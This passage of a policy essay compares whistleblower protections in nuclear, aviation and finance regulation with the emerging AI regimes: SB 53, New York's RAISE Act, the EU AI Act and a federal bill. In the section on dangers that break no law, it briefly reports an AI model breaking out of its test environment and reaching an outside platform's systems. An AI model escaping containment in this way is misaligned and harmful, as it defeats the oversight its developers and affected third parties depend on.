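The president had already changed the NRC's aims. Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, told it to weigh the benefits of nuclear power to the economy and national security alongside safety. The order also set 18-month deadlines for rewriting the NRC's regulations and for deciding applications for new reactors. Its main argument, according to the Clean Air Task Force's *Actions to Address Executive Order 14300*, was that the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorised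 since have entered commercial operation. In its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*, the NRC said its focus was on "activities that add power to the grid", and that every rule on its list except the annual fee schedule was deregulatory.

Neither the order nor the ruling changes Section 211, but both may affect how much attention the NRC gives to workers' reports. In April 2026 the commissioners approved changes to reactor oversight that will produce fewer written findings of very low safety significance. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) quotes their instruction to prepare inspectors for other work "as the agency’s resource focus shifts from oversight to licensing". The NRC also had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement, according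 to GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September.

The Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group that supports nuclear power, has proposed that the NRC go further and stop inspecting, investigating or enforcing on the basis of its safety-conscious work environment policy alone. The NRC has not adopted the proposal, which would have ruled out the inspection that found the two departments at Palisades.

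### Dissent inside the NRC

NRC staff have formal ways to disagree. Under the agency's policy (NRC 2015), an employee or contractor could file a differing professional opinion against an established position or a management decision. A separate non-concurrence procedure let staff refuse to agree to a document while colleagues were still preparing it. In March 2026 the agency revised these procedures, which it groups as the Differing Views Program.

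The most notable change to the NRC's program for handling staff dissent is a target for how long each dispute should take, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Non-concurrences had historically taken 59 business days. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 had directed the NRC to ensure that a dissent's effect on decisions and schedules matched its importance to safety. Mike King, a senior NRC official, called the changes common sense and said minor issues should not take years to settle.

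There is a reasonable case for settling staff disagreements faster. A reviewer who holds up a licence over a formatting dispute takes staff time away from safety checks, and slow procedures also discourage dissenters. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) summarises a workshop and interviews with former NRC staff, including five former commissioners. Participants regarded the agency's dissent procedures as critical to its safety culture, but they wanted quicker decisions and ways to settle disagreements without escalating them.

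The weakness is that someone has to decide early how much a dissent matters, often before anyone has examined it properly. NRC staff had known for years about the practice George Galatis reported at Millstone and had not thought it important. A target of a few weeks will do harm if managers cut serious disputes short to meet it instead of letting them run over. Nothing published so far shows whether they will. An annual count of dissents, with how long each took and how many changed the decision, would help to settle the question.

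### The argument over independence

Supporters of the reforms can argue that independence never guaranteed vigilance, since the NRC had its full legal protection while it overlooked the fuel practices at Millstone. Neither the FAA's administrator nor the FDA's commissioner has comparable protection from removal, and both agencies have licensed dangerous products for decades. A president also answers to voters, who are worse off if reactors take too long to build.

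Opponents answer that the danger lies in particular decisions. A commissioner who can be fired at any time has a reason to consider how a delay would hurt the president, and a whistleblower's report is often a reason for delay. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, makes the broader case in the group's *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence*, where he accuses the agency of replacing realistic tests of plant security with a "stage-managed event". The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), which supports faster licensing, also warns Congress and the administration not to damage public confidence in the NRC's independent oversight.

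The Palisades case is the best available evidence, and it fits both views. In October 2026, more than three months after the Court's ruling, the NRC publicly identified the problem at a plant the administration wanted restarted, but it also let the restart go ahead on schedule.

The administration has made a bigger change for some workers by removing certain reactors from NRC oversight. An Energy Department pilot program oversees experimental reactors that private companies are building, some of them outside government sites, and aims to have three running by 4 July 2026. The NRC only advises (Michigan Public, 2025). Department officials rewrote their safety rules for the program and shared them with ten companies, but the public learned of them only when journalists obtained copies (Michigan Public, 2026). Like Tamosaitis, a technician who found a forged weld record at one of these reactors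 would be reporting to a department that wants the project finished.

### Protection without a licence

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what listed companies tell investors but does not license what they make. Since 2010 it has run one of the most active whistleblower programs in the country. People can submit tips anonymously if they have a lawyer. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the whistleblower receives between 10 and 30 per cent of them, and the SEC has paid out more than $2 billion in these awards.

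The SEC can also punish retaliation. In 2016 it fined International Game Technology, a maker of casino machines, $500,000 for dismissing an employee who had reported that the company's accounts might be wrong. The SEC also has a rule similar to the NRC's ban on agreements that discourage reporting, and in 2015 it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for breaking it. KBR had required employees interviewed in internal investigations to sign a form threatening discipline if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC had no evidence that KBR had ever used the form to silence anyone.

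Securities law can address a safety problem indirectly. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the 737 MAX after the Lion Air crash. The SEC had to show that Boeing knew of a safety problem with MCAS and reassured the public anyway, but it did not have to decide whether the aircraft was safe to fly. The penalty came more than three years after the second crash, however, and the SEC had no power under securities law to ground the aircraft in the meantime.

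Private fraud suits have a similar limit, because they depend on standards that someone else has written. At Hanford, the qui tam suit made the contractors pay when the Energy Department had not, but the relators could call the parts deficient only because the contract required nuclear-grade quality. Such suits are much harder to win when the regulator is satisfied with the product, as the FDA was with Pfizer's vaccine.

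| Job | Energy Department sites | Securities law | Private fraud suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the report | The department or the safety board | SEC, anonymously through a lawyer | Justice Department, under seal |
| Investigate the hazard | The department, with the board advising | Only what the company told investors | Only whether the government got what it paid for |
| Punish the employer for retaliation | The department, three times in the 20 years to 2016 | SEC | Nobody |
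| Compensate the person | Labor Department or a court | Labor Department or a court | A court, plus a share of any recovery |

Without a licensing authority, people can still make reports and receive compensation under the law, and in finance retaliation can be punished. But it is much harder to find out whether a pump or a fuselage is dangerous and to make someone repair it before it fails.

### What the regulator contributed

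A specialist regulator can tell whether a whistleblower's report is correct. The NRC's engineers can assess a cooling analysis and the FAA's can assess a rivet hole, whereas OSHA's investigators do not try to make such technical judgments. The safety board at Hanford had this ability too, although it did not issue licences.

A licensing authority also has routine access to the plant, so its inspectors are there before anyone complains and can return to check repairs. The Energy Department's inspector general had to ask for Busche's documents after the event, and did not get them. The NRC might also have faced claims of legal privilege, but a company that needs its licence has more to lose by refusing.

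Control over a plant's licence gives a regulator real leverage, as the long shutdown at Millstone showed, but that leverage is easy to overrate. The Energy Department could have withheld its contractors' fees or ended their contracts, but it was not independent of the project and rarely used that power against contractors who intimidated their staff.

In all three industries, whistleblowers received compensation through the Labor Department, the courts or a settlement, not directly from the regulator. Regulators could not guarantee confidentiality either. Japan's nuclear regulator disclosed a whistleblower's name, and pilots trust NASA with reports of their mistakes largely because it has no power over them.

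A licence also did not make a regulator willing to act. When a regulator was unwilling, the outcome depended on whether the whistleblower could turn to another body. Boutris and Peters had the Special Counsel and Congress, and Tamosaitis had the safety board. Sugaoka had already written to the only authority that could inspect the plant, and that authority took two years to tell the public.

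## What would carry over to AI, an industry with no licensing authority?

An American AI company does not need permission to train or release a powerful model. As of December 2026, several public bodies accept reports from employees who think a model is dangerous, but none in the United States has a clear power to stop the release, and few could check whether a report is right.

### Who receives reports now

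The main American law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in force since January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

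Companies must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The public can also report incidents to the office, and employees can take concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. In its legal analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, LawAI doubts that these reports would lead to much action, because the emergency office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, the attorney general has no clear mandate unless the company has broken a law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

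California law protects any employee who reports a violation of law, including SB 53. Only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. Contractors have neither protection, although AI companies often hire them to attack models in search of weaknesses. An earlier version of the bill protected contractors, according to a California Assembly analysis. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed the protection.

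New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar duties to publish safety plans and requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which licenses banks and insurers but will not license AI developers. The act does not itself protect whistleblowers. They rely on the state's general labour law, which is broader than California's because it covers contractors and any substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

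Congress has passed no such law, and the most recent national commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed an accord (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

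The European Union has gone further. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the AI Act of 2024, opened an online channel in November 2025 that whistleblowers can use anonymously. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model, fine its maker up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and order the company to restrict or withdraw the model. The power to withdraw a model gives the Commission some of a licensing authority's leverage, although it does not approve models in advance.

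The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and shareholders as well as employees. LawAI notes that it also covers family members, which would matter in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. Once a worker shows that she made a report and was then penalized, the employer must prove that it had other grounds for the penalty. Each country writes the directive into its own law, so compensation varies. An employee at a company's California headquarters could write to the AI Office, but would struggle to claim compensation in, say, an Irish court.

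### The federal bill

Three Republican and three Democratic senators, including Chuck Grassley of Iowa, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, on 15 May 2025. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of any employer engaged in commerce, not only AI developers. They could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a manager, a regulator, law enforcement or Congress. The House has a companion bill, H.R. 3460.

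The bill borrows AIR21's procedure and its contributing-factor test. Unlike aviation workers, employees covered by the bill can take the case to a federal court and a jury if the Labor Department has not decided it in 180 days. An employee who wins gets the job back and twice the lost pay. No contract can waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration.

Under the bill, a case can reach court only after a complaint to the Labor Department, and AIR21's rules give an employee 90 days to make one. Someone who waits a year would probably have lost the claim, even though the bill allows up to six years to bring a court case. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) count the six-year limit among the bill's strengths in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

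The Senate referred the bill to a committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons of Delaware offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes in some form. In August, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) judged in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the amendment was the proposal's best chance of a vote. They noted that the Great American AI Act, a broader House draft, also contains whistleblower protections.

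That draft could remove as much protection for whistleblowers as it adds. It would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If SB 53's duties were among them, a Californian who reported a misleading safety statement might no longer be reporting a violation of the law, unless Congress had put an equivalent duty in federal law.

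| | California | New York | EU | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Labour law in force; RAISE Act from January 2027 | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 | Pending |
| Who has protection | Employees | Employees and contractors | Workers, contractors, applicants, some relatives | Employees and contractors, past and present |
| Danger that breaks no law | Safety staff only, above a high threshold | Yes | No | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately |
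| Remedy | Court order and legal costs; damages disputed | Job, back pay, punitive damages | Varies by country | Job, double back pay, damages |

### What each part of the older regimes needs

Many of the protections for nuclear and aviation workers do not depend on the NRC or the FAA, so Congress could copy them for AI by statute. Others would need a new institution or a set of technical rules.

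| Element | What it needs | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing-factor test | A statute | In SB 53 and the federal bill |
| Kick-out right | A statute | In the federal bill; Californians can sue directly |
| Ban on silencing agreements | A statute | In SB 53 for safety staff; partly in the federal bill |
| Job back while the case continues | A statute | By court order in California; automatic under the federal bill if OSHA finds retaliation |
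| Expert check of the reported hazard | A body to receive reports | EU AI Office; no clear American equivalent |
| Fines for retaliation | A body to impose them | Up to $10,000 in California; none in the federal bill |
| Checks on whether staff feel free to speak | A body with access to staff | None |
| Confidential reports of honest mistakes | A body that cannot punish the reporter | None |
| Finding that a product is too dangerous | Written standards | Mostly each company's own framework |
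| Private fraud suits | Written standards and a government customer | Possible for AI the government buys |
| Halting work until the company fixes a problem | A licence, or a power to withdraw the product | EU only |
| Banning a manager from the industry | A licence | None |

The ban on silencing agreements shows how much a statute can do on its own. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. The NRC and the SEC both prohibit agreements that discourage people from reporting to them. The federal AI bill would only make such an agreement unenforceable against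 someone who had already reported. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to outlaw the agreement itself, because an employee who does not know that a clause is void will obey it.

A confidential reporting program like NASA's does not need a licensing authority to run it. But pilots use NASA's program partly because it can save their licences, and AI engineers have no licences to lose. They might still report a botched experiment to a neutral body if their employers promised not to discipline them for it, as airlines do in their own programs. AI companies could make that promise without waiting for Congress.

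Someone from outside the company has to check whether staff feel free to speak, by interviewing them in private and publishing the result. The Energy Department's experience with its contractors shows why a company should not interpret its own survey. The external auditors promised in the September accord could do this if the companies let them. But the accord sends the auditors' reports to a committee of the company's own board, whereas the outside consultants at Millstone reported to the NRC as well as to the company.

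Written standards are harder to produce for AI. George Galatis could compare Millstone's refuelling with the safety analysis behind its licence. No comparable document specifies how much help with a biological weapon makes an AI model too dangerous to release. SB 53 instead holds each company to its own framework, which the company can rewrite if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is better than no standard, because an employee can compare what the company does with what it promised, but the company can weaken the standard when a model fails to meet it.

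### A missing test result

Suppose a biologist at a large AI company in San Francisco tests whether new models could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. She runs five tests on a model before its release. In four, it helps little more than a search engine would. In the fifth, it helps untrained people so much that it crosses the threshold at which the company's framework requires extra safeguards. The company releases the model with a safety report that describes only the other four tests. She emails the head of safety to ask about the fifth, and five weeks later the company dismisses her, citing poor collaboration.

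She has a good case under SB 53. The company had to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, so leaving one out may break that rule, the ban on misleading statements and the company's duty to follow its own framework. She doesn't need to prove that the model is dangerous. Her email to a manager is protected, and a report to the attorney general would be too.

The company might reply that the fifth test was badly designed and that it left the result out in good faith. The ban on misleading statements does exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. The company might also say that publishing the result would help terrorists. The law lets a company redact a document to protect public safety or trade secrets, but the published version must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and the company must keep the full text for five years. Leaving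 out a result without any note is therefore suspicious, and the attorney general could ask for the original.

If the attorney general wins, the company pays at most $1 million for each violation. A company with revenue of $5 billion a year brings in that much in under two hours. SB 53 doesn't give anyone the power to withdraw the model or make the company repeat the test.

To get her job back, she can sue under the contributing-factor test and ask a judge to reinstate her while the case continues. The judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues, a concept also used in nuclear regulation, and the order stays in force during an appeal. Sources disagree about what else she could win. Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) says that relief is limited to court orders and legal fees, while LawAI expects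 that she could also claim damages.

An AI whistleblower should be careful about whom she tells. Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* points out that SB 53 does not make clear whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority", or whether "attorney general" means California's or the U.S. attorney general. The law does not explicitly protect her if she tells a journalist instead.

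The federal bill would clearly protect her if she went to Congress, but it would give her a weaker argument about what she reported. The company's omission may break California law, but the bill covers only federal law. Unless the company also deceived its investors or a federal agency, she would have to rely on the clause about danger and show that she reasonably believed the company had failed to respond appropriately to the danger. The company would point to a filter it had added to block questions about pathogens, and the two sides would argue about whether that was an appropriate response.

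If she won, double back pay might only replace what she had lost, because it may not include equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. If the biologist earned the same, half of it in equity, and spent a year out of work, twice her cash salary would be $557,000, the same as her lost pay. If back pay included equity, she would receive about $1.1 million. Courts have not settled whether it does.

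The bill would also leave the fifth test unexamined. It protects reports to "the appropriate regulatory official" but does not create such an official, so her report might go to a congressional office that has no biologist and no right to enter the company.

Suppose the United States licensed AI developers as it licenses reactors. The biologist calls the regulator, which records the missing result and her dismissal as separate allegations and gives the result to its own specialists. They can demand the test records within days and compare them with a published limit. If the model exceeds that limit, the regulator can order the company to withdraw the model or add safeguards, without waiting to learn why the company dismissed her. It could later fine the company, ban the responsible manager from the industry, and interview the rest of the testing team.

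The whistleblower would still have to get her job back through the Labor Department, and the regulator might be slow to act on the hazard, as the NRC was at Millstone. But this system would add an engineer or biologist whose job is to find out whether she is right, and the power to act on the answer.

### Danger that breaks no law

The biologist's case is easier than many because California happened to have a rule about the document. Most warnings about AI concern conduct that no rule forbids. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened to an employee who had spotted the weakness beforehand and warned the government. No existing law clearly protects that person. Brook Jackson had a similar problem with her complaints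 about safety in the vaccine trial.

The Whistleblower Protection Act gives supporters of the federal bill a strong precedent. Its similar clause has been in force since 1989 and has shown no sign of making federal agencies unmanageable. Under the bill, employees would not have to wait for a legislature to anticipate a hazard before reporting it, which is particularly valuable because AI changes faster than legislatures can act.

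The objection is that, without written standards, "danger" may mean little more than disagreement between experts. An AI company has hundreds of researchers, and every release probably worries some of them. If each worry is a protected report, managers will hesitate to dismiss anyone who has voiced one, and a judge or jury will have to decide whether a belief about a new technology was reasonable. The New Jersey court that rejected Grace Pierce's claim in 1980 had the same concern.

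The word "specific" resolves much of the objection. The federal appeals court that reviews cases under the 1989 act considers how likely, imminent and serious the harm is. The biologist's test result would probably qualify. A researcher's belief that some future model will escape human control might not, because it is hard to say when that would happen or how likely it is. The concerns in the 2024 open letter included the loss of control over future systems, so the standard could leave out some of the letter's signatories.

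SB 53 sets a much higher threshold. It protects reports of lawful dangers only when a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not count, nor would a cyberattack of any size that a person had ordered a model to carry out. An engineer cannot be expected to calculate whether a flaw will kill 45 people or 55. The threshold is sensible for deciding which companies' accidents the state should investigate, but it is a poor test of whether an employee who reports a danger should be protected from being fired.

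A different flaw in the federal bill is its requirement that the company "failed to appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau and colleagues say federal whistleblower law has never used the phrase, and they want it removed because it gives employers a ready-made defence. Another problem is that when an employee tells her manager about a danger the afternoon she discovers it, the company has not yet had a chance to respond, so on a literal reading she has not reported any failure. Congress had to correct a similar mistake about internal reports in the nuclear law.

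The EU directive has the same gap, since it covers only breaches of law. The gap matters less there because the AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may itself be a breach. A broad safety duty on companies may therefore do more for whistleblowers than a broad whistleblower clause, because it also gives the regulator a rule to enforce.

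### Trade secrets, security and weak claims

AI companies have unusually valuable secrets. A report about the fifth test might describe which questions the model answered and how well, and a report about security might contain the information a thief needs. A company can reasonably worry that an employee's copy of these details will reach Congress or a newspaper.

The laws partly address the risks to trade secrets and security. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law, and officials who share a report with other parts of government must "strongly consider" those risks. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill explicitly protects employees who disclose information publicly. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already protects an employee who gives a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law.

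The 2016 immunity does not mention dangers that break no law. The federal AI bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, so a company could argue that an employee who handed over secret test results about such a danger had acted unlawfully and lost her protection. A sentence extending the immunity to reports under the bill would solve this.

Secrecy can also be a reason to protect more reports. The federal bill lists weak security among the things employees may report, because a foreign government's theft of an advanced model would itself be a serious harm, and a company embarrassed by its defences has a strong incentive to keep quiet about them. The objection does show that it matters who receives a report. A secure office with cleared technical staff could handle the biologist's data far more safely than 535 members of Congress could, but she currently has no such office to call.

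Gitau and colleagues would go further and protect public disclosure when official channels have failed or danger is imminent. The EU directive already has similar conditions, but this protection would be new in American law. It is also the proposal most open to the security objection, because nobody can take back a published recipe or software flaw. Protecting only descriptions of the danger that leave out technical details might be a workable compromise.

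Employers also object that broad protection invites weak claims. Grassley's bill gives them some grounds, since it defines AI to include almost any software that learns from data and covers almost every employer in the country. A hospital clerk who criticised a scheduling program could file a complaint with OSHA, which might delay the biologist's. California avoided this by covering only developers of the largest models, but it excluded their contractors.

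Though broad, the bill leaves out some of the people best placed to find a problem. AI companies let outside organisations test their models before release, often without payment. Researchers at these organisations don't work for the AI company, so the bill would not stop it from cutting off their access after a critical finding. The 2002 law for listed companies had a similar gap. Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy objected that by 2010 the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress amended the law that year. Including evaluators in the AI bill from the start would be easier than amending it later.

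Gitau and colleagues also propose a presumption, borrowed from California, that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. This would help in cases like that of a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. But the presumption would also help an employee who sends a safety email because she expects to lose her job. The contributing-factor test already lets a judge draw conclusions from timing, so the gain may not justify the extra disputes it would cause.

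### What should come first?

Supporters of passing the protections now can argue that Congress could do it quickly. The Labor Department has applied the AIR21 rules for 25 years, and a bill of a few pages could extend them to AI. Six senators who agree on little else have already signed one. Regulators in other industries usually learned what to regulate from people inside the companies, and Congress cannot write sensible standards for AI while the industry's employees are afraid to describe what they have seen. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in support of the bill that employees have "firsthand knowledge of practices that may jeopardize public safety" (Office of Senator Coons, 2025).

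Sayidali and colleagues add that Congress passed the financial whistleblower laws only after Enron and the 2008 crisis. Passing this bill now would not prevent anyone from creating a regulator later. The weak point is the Labor Department, which has long delays and a shrinking whistleblower staff, so the 180-day kick-out right is one of the bill's most valuable clauses.

Carson's group nevertheless puts standards first. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, ARI (2026) and allied organisations asked for mandatory government safety standards and compulsory independent audits. They listed whistleblower protections among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". They argue that transparency is not enough without binding rules, and experience in the older industries supports this. Ed Pierson kept his job and took his concerns to Boeing's board, but the factory kept running.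 A law that protected the biologist's salary but left the model on sale would have left the more important problem unsolved.

The difficulty is getting a regulator. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that senators were negotiating a bill in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The bill would have been the closest the US had come to licensing AI, but *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

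House members have proposed pieces of such a system. *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a bill that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. Two more bills appeared in July. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) covers one on audits and transparency reports, and *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) covers one that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, wants the new Congress to act. But even if a law passed quickly, developing the standards would take years, and employees would have no federal protection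 in the meantime if Congress insisted on finishing the standards first.

The Federal Trade Commission could fill part of the gap. The Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announces a bill that three House members from both parties introduced in October to protect people who report wrongdoing at companies under the commission's jurisdiction. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a safety report with a missing result might be deceptive. As with the SEC and the 737 MAX, though, the commission would judge what the company said about the model, not whether the model was safe.

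The argument for rewards is that back pay cannot compensate an AI company employee whose savings are mostly in her employer's stock, and few companies will hire a known whistleblower. A share of a large penalty might compensate her, and it would attract the experienced lawyers who make fraud suits possible. Rewards also need little new bureaucracy, since the SEC pays them out of the penalties it collects.

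Rewards need large penalties, and AI law has few. On the SEC's terms, a single violation of SB 53 fined at the maximum would earn a whistleblower nothing, because penalties must exceed $1 million. Two such violations would earn 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties, or $200,000 to $600,000, roughly a year's pay for the biologist. The European maximum fine, 3 per cent of turnover, would be $150 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion, and the reward would be $15 million to $45 million. Rewards that large would change people's behaviour, but only after a legislature had defined the violations and an agency had proved one. Rewards might also tempt an employee to wait for a small violation to grow and bring a larger penalty, and in safety matters people could die as a result.

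Supporters of company channels argue that the people who can interpret the fifth test already work at the company. The head of safety can rerun it within a week, while an outside agency would need months to understand it, and confidential information stays inside the company. Many whistleblowers try their own company first, as most of the drug company relators did. The skipped 787 test in South Carolina shows that an internal report can work as intended. SB 53 strengthens these channels by requiring large developers to accept anonymous reports from covered employees, update the reporter every month, and share the reports every quarter with all directors except those accused of wrongdoing.

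All this depends on managers wanting to know about problems. LawAI warns that a company can probably work out who sent an anonymous report, especially if only a few safety staff may use the channel, and that the law does not explicitly forbid it to try. The biologist's team, for example, may have six members, only one of whom ran the fifth test. The September accord leaves companies to police themselves, though it says that codifying the steps in law "may make sense" over time. Until then, an employee whose board ignores her has to go outside the company, and the internal channel works better when managers know she can.
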